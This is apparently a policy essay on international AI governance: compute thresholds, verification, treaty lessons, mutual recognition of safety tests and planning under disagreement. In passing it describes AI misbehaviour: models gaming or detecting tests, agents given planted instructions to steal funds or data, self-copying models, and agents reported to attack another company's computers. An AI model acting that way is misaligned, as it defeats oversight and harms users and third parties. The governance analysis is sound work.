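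A limit on training needs a number, and governments have moved closer to agreeing on one. GCSP reports that South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards framework both use a reference point near 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in the American state laws. But these figures only decide which models get extra scrutiny, and a government willing to examine a model above a threshold may be unwilling to forbid it. A cap would also have to be lowered regularly, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing power, and a small team can look for such methods without a giant data centre.

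### What inspectors could see

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, lists four ways to check what AI developers do: audits by inspectors, software records that are hard to falsify, chips that provide evidence of how they were used, and legal protection for employees who report violations. The table compares what inspectors could learn from different kinds of evidence.

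| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and records | Who owns large amounts of computing power | Smuggled chips or secret domestic production |
| Power use, heat and satellite images | A large data centre that nobody declared | A small or disguised one, and what any of them is computing |
| Traffic in and out of a data centre | Whether the declared work matches the records | Work done at another site |
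| Test results | What a model can do in the test | Abilities that it hides, and models that nobody submits |
| Staff interviews and tip-offs | Secret projects and false records | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check a data centre's traffic without requiring both sides to trust the same chips. The inspector records a hash and a time for all data that enters or leaves. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. If the inspector later asks what the computers were doing, the operator has to show that its declared work would have produced the recorded traffic. This could expose a secret training run in a declared data centre, but the method does not cover undeclared ones.

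A hidden data centre becomes easier to find as it grows. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an analysis that found inspectors could detect a facility equivalent to 10,000 H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip often used as a unit of computing power. At about 40% of their top speed, that many chips would take nine or ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations. A site half that size might go unnoticed but would need about a year and a half, so detection at this scale would slow a cheat down considerably without stopping it.

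*How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that the figure is based on one study, which does not show how small a facility inspectors could find, and that researchers have studied deliberate concealment too little. It also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement and how they would respond to a violation. Commercial secrecy and national sovereignty may prevent inspections well before technical limits do.

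### How sure a government has to be

No inspection system will catch every violation, but a deterrent does not have to. Let g be what a country gains by cheating without getting caught, L what it loses if others catch it in time, and d the chance that they do. Cheating does not pay on average if d × L is greater than (1 − d) × g, which means that

d > g / (g + L).

If the penalty for getting caught is nine times the possible gain from cheating, a detection chance above 10% is enough to deter a country. The chance has to be above 50% if the penalty and the gain are equal, and above 95% if cheating could win a lasting advantage worth 19 times the penalty.

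This is why the three rules need different amounts of verification. The gain from letting software launch nuclear weapons is small or negative, so the rule against it can hold with almost no checking. A government might expect an enormous gain from secretly developing self-improving AI, so deterring it would take nearly perfect detection or a very heavy penalty. The rule on biological weapons falls between the two. Careless companies would commit many of the violations, so regular testing could catch a good share of them.

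False alarms matter too. Suppose China thinks there is a 10% chance that the United States is cheating, and its monitoring system catches 90% of violations but also raises an alarm in 5% of cases where there is no violation. After an alarm, China should put the chance of cheating at two-thirds. One alarm in three would be false, so the two governments would need a quick way to discuss an alarm before either retaliated. Without an alarm, China should put the chance of cheating at only about 1%, which would make it far more confident than it needs to be to show restraint in the assurance game. Verification can partly replace trust, but only if each side believes that the monitoring works.

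### Wagman's warning signs and brakes

Shlomit Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) expects no early agreement between the two countries on privacy, censorship, military uses of AI or the values it should serve. She thinks they need to agree only on preventing catastrophe, because neither would benefit from losing control of systems that copy themselves, speed up the development of their successors, evade oversight or enable catastrophic biological or cyber attacks.

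Wagman would not wait for such systems to appear. Governments would agree in advance on warning signs, which could include:

- rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual jumps in the use of computing power
- development practices that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

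If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified steps. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice.

Wagman (2026) takes her model for enforcement from finance. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, she argues that nuclear arms control is the wrong comparison for AI, because nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities, whereas private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure. In her plan, governments would turn a few shared norms into criteria about real-world outcomes, and independent panels from the public and private sectors would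 assess companies and states against those criteria. Those that complied would gain trust and access to markets, and those that did not would face rising costs. She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential but wants a wider coalition, such as the G20, to put lasting pressure on both.

Acting on early signs makes sense, because a penalty is useless once a country that cheats has gained a decisive lead. But several of the signs would first appear inside a company, where a foreign government could not see them. AI already does a growing share of AI research, so the agreement would also have to specify how much that share can grow before a pause is required. A trigger would probably stop the leader first, and the United States might see a pause as favoring China unless China had to pause at the same time.

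The comparison with finance is weakest on penalties. FATF can pressure a small country because banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with that country. No coalition could isolate the United States or China as easily, and each can veto UN sanctions. The plan would probably work better for bringing other countries up to a standard that Washington and Beijing already supported than for forcing either of them to comply.

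### What treaties have achieved

A ten-year review led by Steven Hoffman concluded in 2022 that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. His team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. They then combined the results of the 82 better studies, as Hoffman describes for Democracy Without Borders.

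Enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that seemed able to improve results in other fields, so Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, advise governments to use it more. The review also found that successful treaties worked more through social pressure and changing norms than through slow legal processes. This is mildly encouraging for the AI summits, since repeated meetings can create such pressure, but most of the summits have not produced a norm specific enough for a government to break.

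The review gives some support to Wagman's choice of finance as a model, but AI safety agreements may lack the incentive that makes finance treaties work. Countries that join trade or finance agreements usually get access to other countries' markets in return, whereas pausing a model means giving something up at once for a benefit that may never be visible. The evidence also covers only a small share of the world's more than 250,000 treaties. Statistical studies are particularly bad at judging agreements meant to prevent rare disasters, because nobody can count the disasters, such as nuclear wars, that a treaty prevented.

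Voluntary agreements can have even less effect. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* studied a code meant to stop rich countries from drawing doctors and nurses away from poorer ones. Four years after its adoption, most interviewees in four high-income countries said it had not significantly changed policy or regulation. The article draws on earlier work by Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen, who found that effective health treaties need incentives that match the parties' interests, institutions that encourage compliance or punish violations, and well-resourced groups that push for implementation. Few AI agreements have such institutions, although they do have well-resourced groups pushing for implementation.

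The Montreal Protocol had all three. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* describes how 24 countries negotiated the treaty in 1987 after scientists linked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to damage to the ozone layer. Every UN member later ratified it. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world followed by 2010.

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had advantages that AI negotiators mostly lack. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch and gave them extra time. Scientists could also check the results by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

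Few companies build frontier models, too, and under a rule on biological weapons they might even have a substitute to sell. A model without the most dangerous biological knowledge would seem hardly different to most customers. Self-improving AI has no such substitute, because rapid progress is what its developers want. A secret training run also leaves nothing in the air for foreign scientists to measure.

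### Whether international law already requires a minimum

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that existing law already obliges governments to act. If so, governments might not need a new agreement. The argument starts from the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration applied to the environment. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

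Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and now extends to public health and dangerous technologies. Many experts fear that AI could cause human extinction, and the paper holds that this threat is serious enough for the principle to apply even though scientists disagree about how likely it is. It also argues that states must regulate AI because the right to life in human rights law gives them a positive duty to protect people. Small island states said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when they made the same case against waiting for conclusive evidence in climate negotiations in 1991.

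Some of the legal authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite support their argument. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has linked precaution to states' duty of care, including where the evidence is incomplete but plausibly points to a risk. In a dispute over a British nuclear plant, it held that prudence required Britain and Ireland to exchange information about the risks and work out how to deal with them. By analogy, governments might have a duty to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents.

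However, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law, and some scholars still apply it only to the environment. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach did not by itself shift the burden of proof, which makes it harder to argue that AI companies must prove their models safe. On a weaker reading, the principle allows governments to regulate an uncertain danger but does not require them to.

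The weaker reading seems safer to rely on. Even if the duty exists, it does not specify a test or a failing score, and governments would still disagree about which measures were cost-effective. China has signed but not ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, and neither China nor the United States accepts the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction. The UN General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change. An opinion could help governments that already wanted to act, but it would not stop a training run.

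### Ceilings, vague words and hard cases

A minimum can become a ceiling if governments treat it as the most that anyone may reasonably ask. Trade law adds to this risk, because a country whose rules go beyond an international standard may have to defend them. The EU lost a WTO case in 1998 over its ban on hormone-treated beef because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. France's asbestos ban survived a challenge in 2001, when the WTO's appeal judges ruled that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists. An AI agreement could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating that each party may set stricter rules. It should also include a date for revising the minimum. The Montreal Protocol at first required members only to halve their CFC use, and they later tightened it to a full phase-out.

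Vague wording is a bigger problem, because it can make governments feel safe without changing what anyone does. Stix and Maas warn that an incompletely theorised agreement may settle on a broad principle such as "responsible AI development". They call this a worst-of-both-worlds outcome, in which the parties stop discussing their disagreements but get no concrete policy. They recommend agreeing on something as specific as a certification scheme with named safety tests. By that standard, even a short joint list of prohibited tasks for AI models would be worth more than another declaration that AI should be safe.

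Specific wording cannot prevent every dispute about a rule's purpose. Suppose the United States and China ban models that can design more contagious viruses, the United States mainly to stop terrorists and China mainly to stop the American armed forces from gaining an advantage. During a later epidemic, an American company wants to use such a model to predict how the virus will mutate, so that it can design a better vaccine. American officials want to allow this because no terrorists are involved, but Chinese officials object because an American company would be using a forbidden model. Each side can sincerely claim to be defending the ban's purpose.

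The two governments could not settle this by consulting the reasons for the ban, because they deliberately left those reasons out of the agreement. They would need a procedure, such as a joint panel that must decide within a few days and can allow a supervised exception. They would also have to specify in the agreement whether the company must wait for the decision. People may die for lack of a vaccine if it must wait, but if it can proceed, the next company may call its weapons research an emergency too.

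A country's reasons for supporting an agreement can also change. Stix and Maas describe how American scientists who agreed on concrete policy goals, and kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles so that neither superpower would think it could attack and survive retaliation. It lasted 30 years. By 2002 the United States was more worried about missiles from smaller hostile states, and withdrew after giving the required six months' notice. Six months could be long enough to train a new frontier model, so an AI agreement should require a departing country to keep admitting inspectors throughout its notice period.

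## Making different national rules work together

A minimum standard would cover only a few catastrophic dangers, so countries would still have different rules on nearly everything else. They can keep those rules and still spare companies from repeating the same tests, and they can use each other's results to catch dangers their own testers missed. The main ways to do this are mutual recognition, tables that match one law's clauses to another's, common technical standards and joint testing.

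### How mutual recognition works

Mutual recognition comes in a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, a country keeps its own rules but lets foreign laboratories test products against them. Under a 1998 agreement between the United States and the European Community, for example, American laboratories can check that telecoms equipment meets European rules. In the stronger form, a country accepts products that meet only the other country's rules. The European Court of Justice imposed this form in 1979, when it held that West Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur just because it contained less alcohol than German law required.

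Suppose again that Canada requires an uplift study and Japan requires only a written exam. Under the weaker form, a Japanese laboratory could run the uplift study on Canada's behalf, which would save time without lowering Canada's standard. Under the stronger form, Canada would accept the exam instead. Either way, the two governments would have to take four steps:

1. They compare what their rules are for. Both want to stop untrained people from making a pathogen, so they can compare their tests for that. Rules with no foreign counterpart, such as China's test questions about subversion of state power, stay outside the agreement.
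2. They accept each other's testers, after checking that the laboratories have the skills, equipment and independence to do the work.
3. They share results in enough detail for the other side to spot a badly run test.
4. They keep a right to refuse a model that passed abroad, as long as they give reasons.

Accepting another country's testers can take the longest. The 1998 agreement also covered inspections of medicine factories, but that part did not work until the United States and the EU rewrote it in 2017, after observing each other's inspections for about three years. The United States accepted the last EU country's inspectors in 2019. AI regulators could go faster by starting with two or three laboratories.

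When a government shares a "pass" result, a foreign regulator also needs to know which version of the model the laboratory tested and how hard the testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities. Developers often update their models, so recognition of a result should lapse when the model or its safeguards change substantially. The classified American benchmark for hacking ability is a poor candidate for recognition because most foreign officials cannot see the test and so cannot judge it.

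Aviation shows why the right to refuse matters. Foreign regulators largely accepted the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, although American officials had left much of the work to Boeing's employees. Two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the plane in March 2019, the day after the second crash. The EU followed a day later, and the United States, whose regulator had made the original mistake, a day after that.

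### Thirty checks or eighteen

Suppose three countries each require ten checks before a model's release, and six of the ten are the same everywhere. A company that complies with each country separately carries out 30 checks. If the countries recognise each other's results on the six common checks, the company does those once and then does four more for each country:

6 + 3 × 4 = 18.

If n countries each require c checks, and s of those checks are common to all of them, recognition cuts the total from nc to nc − (n − 1)s. The saving depends heavily on the overlap. If only two checks were the same, the company would still have to do 26.

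Recognition also brings back the danger of shared mistakes, and how serious it is depends on whether the fault lies in the test or in the laboratory. For example, a test could have a blind spot that hides 10% of dangerous models from anyone who uses it, and a laboratory's own mistakes could let through 10% of the remaining dangerous models.

| How three countries check for one danger | Dangerous models that get through |
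|---|---|
| One laboratory runs one test for all three | 19% |
| Three laboratories run the same test | 10.1% |
| Three laboratories run different tests | 0.7% |

Repeating the same test in three places catches nearly all of the laboratories' mistakes but none of the problems in the test's blind spot. Using different tests works much better, although the last row assumes that their blind spots are unrelated.

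Countries could recognise each other's results on four of the common checks and keep their own tests for the two that concern catastrophes. The company would then do four checks once and six in each of the three countries, for a total of 22 instead of 30. This seems a good compromise, provided each government sees the others' results on those two tests.

### Matching clauses and sharing standards

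A crosswalk is a table that shows which clauses in one set of rules correspond to clauses in another. The US standards agency, NIST, and Singapore's government published one in 2023 for their voluntary AI frameworks. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, recommends crosswalks to help organisations cope with the growing number of AI standards, of which he analysed more than 500. A short crosswalk between the EU's and New York's rules on frontier models might look like this:

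| Subject | EU | New York | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written risk framework | The AI Office can read it | The public can read it | Close; one document with a public version could serve both |
| Risk assessment for a new model | A detailed Model Report | A published summary | Partial; the summary can draw on the report |
| A model copies its own weights, without injuries | Report within five days | Report only in some cases | Partial; New York may learn nothing |
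| Models that only the developer uses | Mostly outside the Act | A risk summary every three months | None |

Crosswalks, which match the requirements of one framework to those of another, take little effort to produce, and governments can publish them without changing any laws. They also reveal gaps, such as the EU's weak coverage of models that companies use only internally. But a crosswalk has no legal force unless a regulator agrees to accept one document in place of another, and two clauses with the same heading can require very different amounts of work.

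Countries can make their rules more compatible by writing the same technical standard into them. The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, for example by assigning responsibilities and reviewing risks. Outside auditors can certify that a company follows it.

Schiff distinguishes process standards, which set the procedures an organisation must follow, from outcome standards, which set a level of performance. ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard. Two companies could both be certified and release models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are, because the standard doesn't set a level of help with biological weapons at which a model fails. Schiff points out that even the technical documents on robustness and bias often set no numerical thresholds. Governments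 could easily recognise each other's ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but this would do little for frontier safety.

The EU has asked its own standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Once the European Commission formally cites a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the corresponding part of the law. The bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, which helped to delay the Act's high-risk rules. They released a first draft, on quality management, for public comment that October. Frontier developers have the Code of Practice instead of these standards.

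CEN and CENELEC did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because it is mainly about risks to an organisation's goals, whereas the EU AI Act protects people's health, safety and rights. A company with an ISO certificate can reuse some of its paperwork in Europe but has to do more to comply with the Act. Countries therefore have to compare the aims of their standards before they accept each other's certificates.

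### Testing the same models together

Government AI institutes have done the most practical work on common tests. Their network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain is coordinating the network's work this year.

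The network has published three joint tests. The first, in 2024, showed that small differences in method can change a model's score. For the second, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), institutes tested models in nine languages besides English, including Cantonese and Kiswahili. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. A model that passes in English may therefore fail in Telugu, so a country has good reason to check foreign results in its own languages.

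*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third test, which covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Singapore's part had 158 tasks, half on each risk. Some directly asked an agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. Others were harmless tasks with a trap, such as a file containing a planted instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agents could use only simulated tools, so they could do no real damage.

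Two other AI models graded the agents, and then people checked the grades. The institutes had used only one AI grader in the previous exercise and wanted to see how much graders differed. They also had to decide how much of each tool's code to translate. They wrote many tools by hand because tools simulated by a language model gave inconsistent answers. Countries that want to accept each other's results will have to settle many such details. Seah and colleagues treat the methods as the main result and the scores as secondary.

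The institutes also agree on general principles. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists eight, including clear objectives, repeatable methods and separate reports for each evaluation. The network then completed its first guide to best practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide covers how to choose benchmarks, make scores comparable and draw out a model's abilities. This is valuable groundwork for mutual recognition, but the members have not agreed on what score counts as failing or promised to act on each other's findings.

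How much to publish was still undecided in February. Canada's institute has since argued for maximum transparency, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards. Governments could share those details privately, though every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

Membership does not give every institute equal control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes that led each of the three exercises also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from labelling results to designing tasks, including ten on fraud, but there is no record of it running a model. The paper also studied twelve African evaluation projects, and found that groups that designed their own tests but did not control the computers, funding or model access were at best partly independent.

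A country in that position can accept foreign results but cannot easily check them, so recognition would be mutual in name only. Money for computers and staff would help, as long as the donor could not withdraw it after an unwelcome finding. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) makes the related argument that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world.

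The United States belongs to the network but did not take part in the third test. In February, NIST (2026) promised that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement in the network. These two aims are compatible, but other members would have reason to worry if American officials opposed a test because American models failed it.

### Four cases from other fields

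Faveri and colleagues looked for lessons in four earlier attempts to make different systems or rules work together. CEIMIA, an AI centre in Montreal, produced the study with funding from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The researchers declare no conflicts of interest, but Google would save money if more countries accepted the same evidence. None of the four cases involves a regulator approving a dangerous product because it trusted another regulator, as happened with the 737 MAX. The researchers also acknowledge the study's focus on Europe and North America.

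The most encouraging case is nanomaterials, which contain extremely small particles. In 2011 the European Commission recommended classifying a material as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles measured between 1 and 100 nanometres. Laboratories had no reliable common way to measure this, so they classified identical materials differently. The NanoDefine project, which had 29 partners from 11 countries, evaluated more than 40 measurement methods, wrote 23 standard procedures and built software to help users choose a method. Laboratories across Europe adopted the procedures, and the Commission drew on the project when it revised the definition in 2022.

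Legal definitions for AI also need a shared method of measurement, but governments have written thresholds faster than they have developed tests. Measuring AI models will be harder than measuring particles, because some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

The EU's INSPIRE Directive of 2007 required governments to publish environmental data in compatible formats so that, for example, countries sharing a river could model floods together. Only Belgium met the 2009 deadline for writing it into national law. By 2023, more than 95% of the required datasets were available, but 35% of the data on rivers and lakes was out of date. Greece and Italy kept separate systems for their own use. The directive's formats also suited fixed datasets better than live sensors.

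This case probably applies to AI better than the others do. Binding law got governments to publish data but could not ensure that the data was good, and the required formats became outdated. AI tests go out of date much faster than maps, so an AI agreement should set the purpose of a test in the main text and let experts update the test itself. It should also require checks on both the number and the quality of reports.

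Twenty countries met in Paris in 1865 and agreed on common rules for sending telegrams across borders. Within a decade, direct lines connected Europe's main economic centres. But the system depended on trust. On 5 August 1914, Britain cut Germany's undersea cables, and in 1917 it intercepted a secret German telegram that helped bring the United States into the First World War. After Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, engineers increasingly adopted "zero-trust" systems, which keep checking every user and device.

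Faveri and colleagues conclude that cooperation should include verification from the start. This is good advice for AI, and governments could apply it by exchanging test records that let another laboratory rerun the tests. But zero-trust computing verifies who sent a message without checking whether its contents are true, so it would not catch a mistaken report that a laboratory signed in good faith.

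The last case is the internet. In the 1980s, TCP/IP, the set of rules that lets different computer networks exchange data, competed with a rival called OSI, which formal international committees had designed. The study credits TCP/IP's victory to engineers who cooperated informally and experimented, but its own account shows that the US government made the difference by adopting TCP/IP and buying equipment that used it. Governments could spread a common AI test in the same way, by buying only models that had undergone it.

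The internet is otherwise a misleading comparison for AI safety standards. Everyone who adopted TCP/IP benefited at once by connecting to more people, whereas a demanding safety test may only delay the company that takes it. Governments never agreed on what the internet should carry, and many now block websites. They may likewise share a format for AI test results long before they agree on which models to allow.

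### A Chinese-led proposal and a scale for incidents

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) contains one of the fullest proposals for recognition that includes China. It is best described as a Chinese-led report with a British co-lead. Zeng Yi is at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is at Cambridge. The report was published by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation with close ties to the Chinese government. Its writing group came entirely from the conference and Chinese research institutions, with comments from experts in several other countries. The report is dated November 2025 but began to circulate as a preprint only a year later.

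The report recommends that major economies take the lead in recognising each other's test results and certificates for high-risk uses of AI. It also calls for shared testing platforms, regular reviews of standards and a common way to grade risks. Poorer countries would get technical help and lighter requirements. Many Western researchers propose something similar, which suggests that mutual recognition could appeal to both sides.

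The report is less convincing on how to achieve this. It gives the UN the central role, which the United States rejects. It also calls for binding mediation and arbitration of international disputes, but does not specify who would arbitrate or what would happen, while a dispute was pending, to a model that passed testing at an American laboratory but failed at a Chinese one.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh point to the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale as a model for grading risks, but they do not propose levels for AI incidents. The nuclear scale runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one before. It covers failed safety systems as well as harm to people, so a near miss can get a rating, and an AI scale could do the same. The levels below are only an illustration, and an incident would get the higher of its two ratings.

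| Level | Harm | Loss of control | Whom the government warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | One safeguard fails but others hold | Nobody abroad; it adds the case to a yearly report |
| 2 | Limited damage, no injuries | An AI system leaves its test environment | Partner institutes, within a week |
| 3 | Injuries or major damage | An AI system attacks outside computers | All affected governments, within 24 hours |
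| 4 | Many deaths | Nobody can reliably stop the system | All governments, at once |

The attack on Hugging Face in July injured nobody, so it might rate only 2 for harm. It would rate 3 for loss of control, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers. With such a scale, the United States and China would know which incidents to raise through their new channel without agreeing on how to regulate the companies involved.

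Someone still has to decide where each accident falls on a severity scale. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Japanese officials first rated it 4, then 5, and a month later 7, the top rating. Uncertainty caused some of the delay, but a government may also hesitate to give its own accident the highest rating. An AI agreement could require a provisional rating within a day and let other governments challenge it.

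The nuclear scale is also only used to describe events. The duty to warn other countries comes from a separate treaty, which governments adopted in 1986, a few months after the Soviet Union was slow to disclose the Chernobyl disaster. Both the United States and China have joined it. This is a hopeful precedent, although countries can detect radiation that crosses their borders and may not be able to detect an escaped AI agent.

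### Who sets the tests and who gets left out

Unelected technical bodies often decide questions of value. Schiff warns that lawmakers are handing responsibility to bodies that are relatively opaque and that private interests have sometimes captured. The scoring of the joint test on agents involved a small value judgment of this kind. An agent failed if it obeyed a planted instruction to steal data, or if it refused to do the harmless task at all. Penalizing refusal is reasonable for a useful assistant, but a very cautious government might prefer the agent that refused.

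Delegation is normal in government. Schiff cites a study which found that more than 99% of major American laws from 1947 to 2016 gave significant responsibility to agencies. But unlike agencies, standards committees mostly do not answer to elected politicians. Governments can limit this problem by letting experts decide how to measure a danger while setting the failing score themselves.

Large companies have an advantage in standards bodies because they can pay staff to attend years of meetings. These companies are hard to exclude because they know the most about the technology. Opening the meetings to everyone would only partly help, since OSI's open process gave its opponents many chances to delay it. Paying independent experts to take part and publishing who proposed each clause would help more.

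Recognition can also spread weak oversight from one country to others. If laboratories in several countries can approve a model for all of them, developers may choose the most lenient one, and laboratories that depend on fees may compete by being lenient. Regulators of ordinary products can address this by retesting a sample, but there are too few frontier models for that to work well. If Canada retested one in ten of the models that a careless foreign laboratory approved, it would have a 53% chance of retesting none of the first six. Canada should retest every model for catastrophic dangers.

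Another risk is that friendly countries recognise each other's tests and become fixed blocs. Pax Silica had grown to 24 members by June, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). It plans a working group on AI security and resilience, according to IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026). Six of the testing network's ten members signed the group's November declaration. China belongs to neither group and could reasonably suspect that the network's tests also served American trade policy.

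Friendly countries should start without China, because waiting for it could mean no mutual recognition at all. They can still publish the tests that are safe to publish, let any country's laboratory run them, and base membership on technical conditions rather than alliances. American and Chinese experts already sit on the same international committee for AI standards, which could turn the published methods into common ones.

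## How a government can plan for lasting disagreement

Minimum standards and mutual recognition both need at least two willing governments, and no government can be sure of finding a partner. The G20 might agree on common rules in 2027, or it might issue another list of aims. Ministers have to write budgets and laws before they know the outcome. They can plan for disagreement by looking for a robust policy, one that works tolerably well whether or not countries agree.

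### Comparing policies by regret

Suppose a government has three options. It can wait for a treaty before it regulates, pass a fixed, strict national rule now, or adopt a rule it can easily adjust and also spend on preparedness, meaning the staff, plans and defences it would need in an emergency. The costs in the table are illustrative and combine the harm from AI with the expense of the policy.

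| Policy | Deep agreement | Minimum agreement | No agreement | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a treaty | 1 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Fixed strict national rule | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Adjustable rule plus preparedness | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Waiting costs the least if countries reach a deep agreement, because the government has not paid for a rule that the treaty replaces. If they reach no agreement, a country that waited has no rule, testers or plan. The strict rule protects the country best without an agreement, but is expensive to undo if a treaty later requires different tests.

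Regret is the difference between what a policy costs in a given future and what the best policy would have cost in that future. Without an agreement, waiting costs 10 and the best policy, the strict rule, costs 4, so waiting has a regret of 6. The strict rule's largest regret is 4 and the adjustable rule's is 2, both of which occur if a deep agreement comes. A government that wants to limit its largest regret should choose the adjustable rule, although it is not the single cheapest policy in any of the three futures.

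This method needs no estimate of how likely agreement is, but a government willing to make one can compare average costs instead. Suppose the only possible futures are deep agreement, with probability p, and no agreement. The average cost is p + 10(1 − p) for waiting and 3p + 5(1 − p) for the adjustable rule. Waiting is better only if p is above 5/7, or about 71%, and three years of summits give little reason for such confidence. The strict rule is better than the adjustable one if p is below one-third. The adjustable rule suits a government that is unsure, and the strict rule suits one that is very pessimistic.

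The answer also changes with the costs. If being unprepared without an agreement cost 20 instead of 10, waiting would make sense only if p were above about 88%. If it cost 6, waiting would make sense if p were above one-third. A government that thinks frontier models are mostly harmless can therefore reasonably wait, so governments that disagree about the danger cannot use the table to settle whether to wait.

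### Preparing without agreeing on the odds

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top of the list. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works badly for AI because experts disagree so much about what will happen and when. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with COVID-19. The British assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years.

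Government planners can start from what the government must be able to do. They imagine a wide range of crises and ask which abilities would help in each. For example, an unreleased model might copy itself onto rented cloud computers. The government can work out today who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let it order the cloud company to shut the model down. It can do this without estimating how likely such an event is.

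The team's pilot covered four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They then ranked government abilities under several decision rules. One rule favoured abilities that help without backfiring, and another counted only protection against the very worst cases. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule. The main exception was a rule that counted only abilities that change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, containing a deployed model ranked first.

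If this result holds up, ministers who disagree about the chance of disaster could still agree on what to fund first. But Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and they treat the ranking as tentative. One of the two top-ranked abilities also depends on other governments, so a government planning for disagreement would still need some diplomacy.

### Rules that expire or respond to others

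The simplest way to make a rule adjustable is to give it a review date. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends clauses that automatically trigger a reassessment, so that obsolete rules do not stay in force by default. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws lessons from aviation certification, adds that a governance document should name the events that end its validity, a time limit that applies even if none of them happens, and the person responsible for starting the review. It finds that no current AI governance instrument does this. A frontier-model rule might, for example, cease to be valid the first time a model evades the required test.

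If legislators do nothing, a law with an expiry date lapses, while one with only a review date stays in force. In the United States, a 2015 law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, during a budget dispute in Congress. The protection lapsed for about six weeks even though it had supporters in both parties. A safety rule should therefore usually stay in force until legislators replace it. Expiry dates are better suited to emergency powers and to federal preemption of state law, where inaction by Congress should return power to the states.

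Frequent changes also create a problem for companies, which need to know when they start training a model what the law will require. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) accepts that regulators cannot remove all uncertainty in advance, but argues that adaptive regulation must still aim at legal certainty and that learning does not justify deliberately vague requirements. Publishing in advance what would trigger a change would address much of this problem.

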